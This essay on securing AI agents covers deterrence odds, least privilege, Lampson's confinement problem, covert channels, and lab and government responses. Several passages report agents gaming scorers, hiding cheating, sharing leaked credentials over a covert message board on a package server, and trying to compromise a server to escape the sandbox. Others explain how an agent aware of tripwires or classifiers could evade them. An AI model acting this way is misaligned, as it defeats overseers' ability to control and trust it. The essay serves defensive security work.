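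The penalty for being caught is even less clear. An employee may lose a job, but an agent's session ends whether or not it is caught. During the Hugging Face incident, some agents ended their own runs to give other agents information about the scorer, so stopping those agents would not have been much of a punishment. *Timely inspection and deterrence* covers cases where an inspector has to detect a violation within a critical time. For an agent that doesn't care what happens after its session, that time might be the session itself, and a reviewer who finds the violation the next morning would be too late to punish it.

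The most plausible penalty for being detected is failing the task. Suppose an agent cares only about finishing. It can finish honestly with probability h, or break a rule and finish unless it is detected, which has probability q. Breaking the rule then succeeds with probability 1 − q, so it improves the agent's chances only if q is less than 1 − h.

If the agent has a 90 per cent chance of finishing honestly, a 10 per cent chance of detection is enough to remove the incentive to break the rule, but if it has only a 10 per cent chance of finishing honestly, the chance of detection must be 90 per cent. If the task is impossible without breaking the rule, only certain detection removes the incentive, because the agent loses nothing by trying. This is consistent with the Hugging Face incident, where almost all the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were ones no model had solved.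 The incident suggests that giving an agent an honest way to finish, or letting it report that it can't, may reduce violations with fewer resources than extra monitoring would need, though it doesn't prove that the agents made such a calculation.

Training can produce a similar result in a model that has no stable goals. If training rewards undetected cheating and penalises detected cheating, then cheating earns more reward on average than honest work whenever the chance of detection is below the threshold. Training will then tend to strengthen the cheating, whether or not the model reasons about the chance of being caught.

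An agent that does think about its odds of being caught may get them badly wrong. It often starts a session with no memory of earlier ones, so it can't learn from experience how often the monitor catches violations. Even an agent with a perfect memory could have misjudged the odds on Prinos and Brush's network, where the number of blocks rose ninefold in two days. Overestimating the odds can help the defender, and may have done so when OpenAI's o3 decided not to run forbidden code because it expected someone to see. But an agent that underestimates the monitor, or believes its targets are imaginary, won't be deterred by a high chance of detection.

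That o3 transcript is one of the few published signs of deterrence in an AI model, and it concerns a grader rather than an endpoint monitor. A laboratory could test deterrence more directly by giving agents the same tempting task, varying the stated chance of inspection, and measuring how often they broke the rule. It would also need to measure how often they hid what they did, since an agent that fears detection may disguise its cheating instead of stopping, as some did in the Hugging Face incident.

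The threshold therefore has to hold for the violation that the agent thinks is hardest to detect. If a check covers 20 per cent of sessions and catches half of the open violations in them but only one in twenty of the hidden ones, the chance of detecting a hidden violation is 1 per cent. With g at 1 and b at 9, the check would deter open violations but not hidden ones, unless hiding them took away nearly all of the agent's gain.

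## Which protections work even if the process knows about them?

A protection that makes a harmful action impossible works regardless of what the agent expects the monitor to catch. For example, an agent with no way to send a file can't send it, even if it expects to go undetected. Deterrence, however, depends on the agent's expectations about the monitor.

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs similarly argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. The key is short and easy to change, so it is the only part worth trying to keep secret.

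In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* applied this to computers as the principle of open design, which holds that a protection should not rely on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Two of the paper's other principles show what such a protection can look like. Under least privilege, each program and user has only the permissions the job requires. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses any access not explicitly granted. *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces the paper's principles to Saltzer's work on Multics, an early multi-user system.

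### Recognising harm or removing the means

A process that knows the behavioural rules can exploit the gaps in them. A permission that lets the accountant's agent send files only to the company's auditor applies to every method of sending a file, including any the defender hasn't thought of.

The permission also works without anyone deciding who is responsible. It would have stopped the agent from uploading totals.csv to a stranger whether the idea came from a fraudulent invoice, the accountant or the agent itself.

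A permission can't prevent harm that the agent can cause through permitted actions. Learning about the permission doesn't give the agent more ways to cause harm, unless it helps the agent find a flaw in the software that enforces the permission. But the permitted actions usually include some harmful ones. The accountant's agent has to be able to edit suppliers.csv, so it can replace a supplier's account number with a fraudster's.

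Some kinds of detection also satisfy open design, meaning they work even if the process knows how they work. One example is a rule that detects a step no attacker can avoid. Another is checking sessions at random, provided the choice of sessions stays secret, like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle.

### A coding agent with one repository

Suppose a developer at the accountant's company asks an agent to fix a bug in the invoicing program. The agent needs access to its model, the shared repository that holds the program's code, and one source of software packages.

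| | What the agent can do | What it can't do | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Use its own identity to read the repository and propose changes | Act as the developer or an administrator, or approve its own changes | It proposes code with a security flaw, and the reviewer misses it |
| Files | Edit a working copy of the code and run the programming tools | Open other projects or saved passwords, or change logs | It damages the copy, or reads a password that someone left in the code |
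| Network | Connect to the repository, the package source and the model service | Connect to any other address, inside or outside the company | It installs a harmful package, or leaks code through a permitted service |

Even if a bug report contains a prompt injection asking for the developer's saved passwords, the agent can't read them or reach the address where the attacker wants them sent. If the agent deletes its working copy, the developer can make another.

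The most serious remaining harm would probably come from code the agent writes. Once a reviewer accepts a change, it runs as part of the invoicing program, which has access to customers' accounts that the agent never had. The limits on the agent don't apply to this code, so the company still needs to review and test it.

The package source is the other weak point. OpenAI had set up Artifactory partly so that its test agents would not have to contact public package servers directly, but the agents used it to get out. The developer's company could reduce this risk by letting the agent download packages but not store anything on the server, and by limiting what the server can contact.

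### What the controls cost and how they fail

An agent that logs in as the developer can do whatever the developer can, and the records won't show which of them acted. If the agent has its own identity, the company can give it fewer permissions and revoke them without locking out the developer, but someone has to create, renew and retire an identity for every agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by ASD's ACSC (Australia's national cybersecurity centre) and agencies in four other countries, recommends that organisations keep a registry of approved agents and regularly compare it with the agents actually running.

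OpenAI had given many of its test workloads the same Artifactory credential, and agents used it to build their first message board without exploiting a flaw. Separate identities would have made it easier to see who was posting and to cut off one agent at a time. But an agent may find someone else's credentials. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board for other agents to use.

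Default-deny networking blocks every outgoing connection that nobody has approved, so it interrupts any task that needs an unapproved address. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive, which the agent could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to compromise the Artifactory server to get online. The attempt failed, so the agent stayed offline that day, but the restriction had also created the obstacle that led to the attack.

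A virtual machine gives an agent its own operating system, separate from the developer's. It uses extra memory and takes time to set up, and the agent can't use whatever the developer has already installed. Flaws in the virtualisation software can let a program escape, but misconfiguration may be the more common problem. When Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations that used its isolation tools, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. The break-ins it disclosed in July also began with a configuration mistake.

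Permissions can protect detection by keeping logs out of an agent's reach. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent that installs security updates and has broad write access to files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person approve any request to delete them. Agents' logs are large and repetitive, which makes them expensive to store and hard to search. Logs also prevent nothing by themselves, as Anthropic learned when it found old break-ins in its own transcripts.

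Human approval requires attention. If a coding agent asks for permission 200 times a day and each request takes 15 seconds to read, the developer spends 50 minutes on them, and will probably stop reading carefully long before the end. Anthropic had a related problem with its training environments, where human reviewers dismissed some correct automated warnings as false positives and left defective environments in use. Approval is more useful if it is rare and the person sees the action itself, such as the file and its recipient, instead of the agent's description of it. ASD's ACSC and its partners would reserve it for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records, and have the system's designers or operators decide which actions qualify. An agent that decides when to ask can avoid the control by not asking.

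### Why isolation is rarely complete

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described the difficulty with shared services decades before AI agents had package servers. It considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem and wanted a solution that would work for any program, including one designed to leak.

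The simplest solution is total isolation, in which the confined program never calls any other program. Lampson rejects this as impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. The alternative is a rule called transitivity, which requires any program that a confined program calls to be confined too, unless the customer trusts it.

OpenAI's setup did not meet this condition. The agents could call Artifactory, which was connected to the outside, and OpenAI had trusted it to pass on only software packages.

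Lampson also requires a confined program to keep no memory between uses. Each OpenAI agent started fresh, but Artifactory kept what earlier agents had left there, so later agents could use it.

Information can escape in three ways:

- Through storage that the confined program can write to and an outsider can read. A message board on a package server is an example.
- Through legitimate channels. Lampson's example is the bill for the program's services, which its owner has to receive. For a coding agent, the most important is the connection to the model provider.
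- Through covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. A program can, for instance, vary how heavily it loads a shared machine while another program measures the speed.

Lampson considers storage fairly simple to protect once the defender has identified all of it, but identifying it all is the hard part. After the Artifactory outage in early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads and restricted the requests agents could make. Agents then started a new message board in a part of the service that OpenAI had not thought of as a place for messages.

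Covert channels are harder to close. In a 1975 reply to Lampson, summarised in slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded that a system could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones seemed to require an unreasonable loss of performance. Lampson suggests limiting how much information a covert channel can carry, which would reduce performance less.

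Whether slowing a leak is enough depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, a 10-megabyte repository would take about two and a half years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take a little over four minutes. A company can tolerate a slow leak of its code more easily than a slow leak of its keys. The best protection for a key is to keep it away from the agent. Anthropic tells outside evaluators to keep the keys to its models outside the test environment. A proxy that handles the agent's connections can also add a password to an outgoing request without showing the password to the agent.

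Lampson's confinement problem covers only leaks. A confined agent can still do damage by changing things it has permission to change, so even a perfect solution would not stop the coding agent from writing a flaw into the invoicing program.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Both companies responded to the summer's incidents with a mix of permissions and detection. Isolation counts as a permission here because it limits what an agent can reach and doesn't depend on assessing the agent's behaviour.

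| Change | Company | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing connections blocked unless approved | Both | Permission |
| Network limits at two independent layers | OpenAI | Permission |
| Stronger isolation for high-risk workloads | Both | Permission |
| Removal of Artifactory from the agents' research environment | OpenAI | Permission |
| Fewer accounts with standing access to sensitive systems | Anthropic | Permission |
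| More sensors on the machines that run agents | Both | Detection |
| Tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them | OpenAI | Detection |
| Reasoning-trace monitoring that can page staff at any hour | OpenAI | Detection |
| Classifier that stops escape attempts in real time | Anthropic | Detection followed by a block |

Anthropic's default block on outgoing traffic, its account reductions and its extra sensors came before the incidents, as part of a company-wide security effort that began in April. Anthropic says this effort did not cover evaluations, especially those run by other organisations, where the company had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

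A block on outgoing traffic works the same way whether the agent is trying to escape or following a mistaken instruction, and whether or not the agent knows how the firewall works. Like a permission, Anthropic's classifier blocks an action before it runs, but it has to recognise that the model is trying to escape, so it can miss an attempt. A model that knew what the classifier looked for might also be able to avoid it. Tripwires depend even more on secrecy, because an agent that knows which files are decoys can leave them alone.

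OpenAI limits network access at two layers, one at the sandbox (the isolated environment around the agent) and one in the surrounding computer cluster. Suppose each layer has a 1 per cent chance of failing during a given period. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. But if half of each layer's risk comes from a single flaw that disables both, such as a shared administrator account, the chance rises to about 1 in 200, or fifty times higher. The risk may be higher still with an agent that searches for flaws, because it can try one weakness after another until something works. OpenAI has therefore added controls to stop workloads from changing their own network limits, and is building tools that use its models to test the defences regularly.

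OpenAI also now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In June the on-call staff had let the evaluation continue. The new rule applies Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default to people, although it still depends on a monitor raising the alert.

Anthropic asks outside evaluators to have the model try to escape the sandbox before testing begins, under close supervision and without internet access, and to confirm that each task is solvable. It also wants them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet may be false. An instruction can reduce accidental overstepping, but it can't block or detect a violation if the model ignores it.

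These changes protect laboratories' own systems, where the company chooses the tasks and can remove a risky service. An ordinary business is less free to remove services because its employees need many of the ones an agent might misuse.

### What governments recommend

ASD's ACSC wrote the May guidance with the US agencies CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. NCSC New Zealand's page for the guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), gives its date as 1 May, before the summer's disclosures. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) followed with interim advice on 20 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

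Both documents recommend a distinct identity for each agent, the fewest possible permissions, several layers of protection, and human oversight of risky actions. They differ in how much autonomy they assume organisations will allow. The May guidance advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The NCSC's advice is mainly for organisations that intend to give agents considerable autonomy, and says they should decide how much risk they will accept.

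The August advice is also more specific about containment. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that agents should always run in a sandbox, with network access denied by default where possible. The NCSC sets out four levels of network restriction, ranging from an agent that can connect to anything to one that has no external network access and uses a locally hosted model. The highest level would also close the coding agent's channel to its model provider. A similar scale for computing runs from no isolation to dedicated hardware.

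The NCSC warns that agents may find flaws in the sandbox, and it advises organisations not to rely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It also wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, which may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the model as well as stopping the process on the machine.

The May guidance is broader and includes more controls that depend on recognising bad behaviour. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend behavioural baselines, alerts when an agent's actions don't match its stated intentions, and trust scores that fall after unusual activity. But they warn that agents may behave differently during evaluations, which would make a high trust score less reliable. They also recommend that agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code. This would expose a tampered harness but, like a hash check, would not detect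 a harmful instruction.

US agencies issued two further sets of voluntary recommendations in October. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes guidance led by CISA and the NSA that urges developers of advanced AI to strengthen their sandboxes and prevent escapes. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that CISA, the NSA and the standards agency NIST recommended ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with rogue agents.

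Least privilege also helps against agents that attackers control. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, a CISA alert dated 30 November 2026, reports numerous US incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. CISA says these tools increase the speed and scale of attacks without changing the techniques or the weaknesses they target, and recommends minimum permissions and several layers of defence.

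### Is a confined agent still useful?

People use agents to handle situations that nobody planned for, but a list of permitted resources has to be written in advance. If the fault in the invoicing program turns out to be in a repository outside the list, the coding agent can't fix it. Lampson accepted this limitation from the start, and noted that a program which works when free may not work under confinement. OpenAI had allowed its agents some web access and packages because certain tasks needed them. The May guidance explicitly puts containment ahead of efficiency, and suggests that organisations also consider simpler ways to handle repetitive tasks, including not doing them.

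Limits that are too tight can also weaken security. A developer who keeps running into them may start the agent under a personal account with full access. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this problem and wanted protections to be easy enough that people would routinely use them correctly.

Limits can vary with the task. The company can give the coding agent access to the second repository for an afternoon, with a credential that expires when the work is done. It can also start with narrow permissions and widen them as it learns what the agent needs. The NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, when people are available to intervene. Permissions tend to accumulate, so someone has to remove old ones. The agent must not be able to extend its own permissions.

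A strong boundary can also make an agent more useful. If the most that can be lost is a disposable copy of the code, the developer can let the agent run commands without approving each one and review only the finished change. The agent should still be able to stop and report that it lacks access.

These replies are most convincing for tasks like the coding agent's, where the developer knows roughly what the work requires. The accountant's agent deals with new customers and suppliers, so the company can't list every legitimate recipient in advance. If most of the agent's files go to the same dozen addresses, the company can permit those and ask the accountant to approve any new one. If the agent sends files to new addresses all day, the company has to interrupt the accountant constantly for approval, rely on detection, or have a person send the files.
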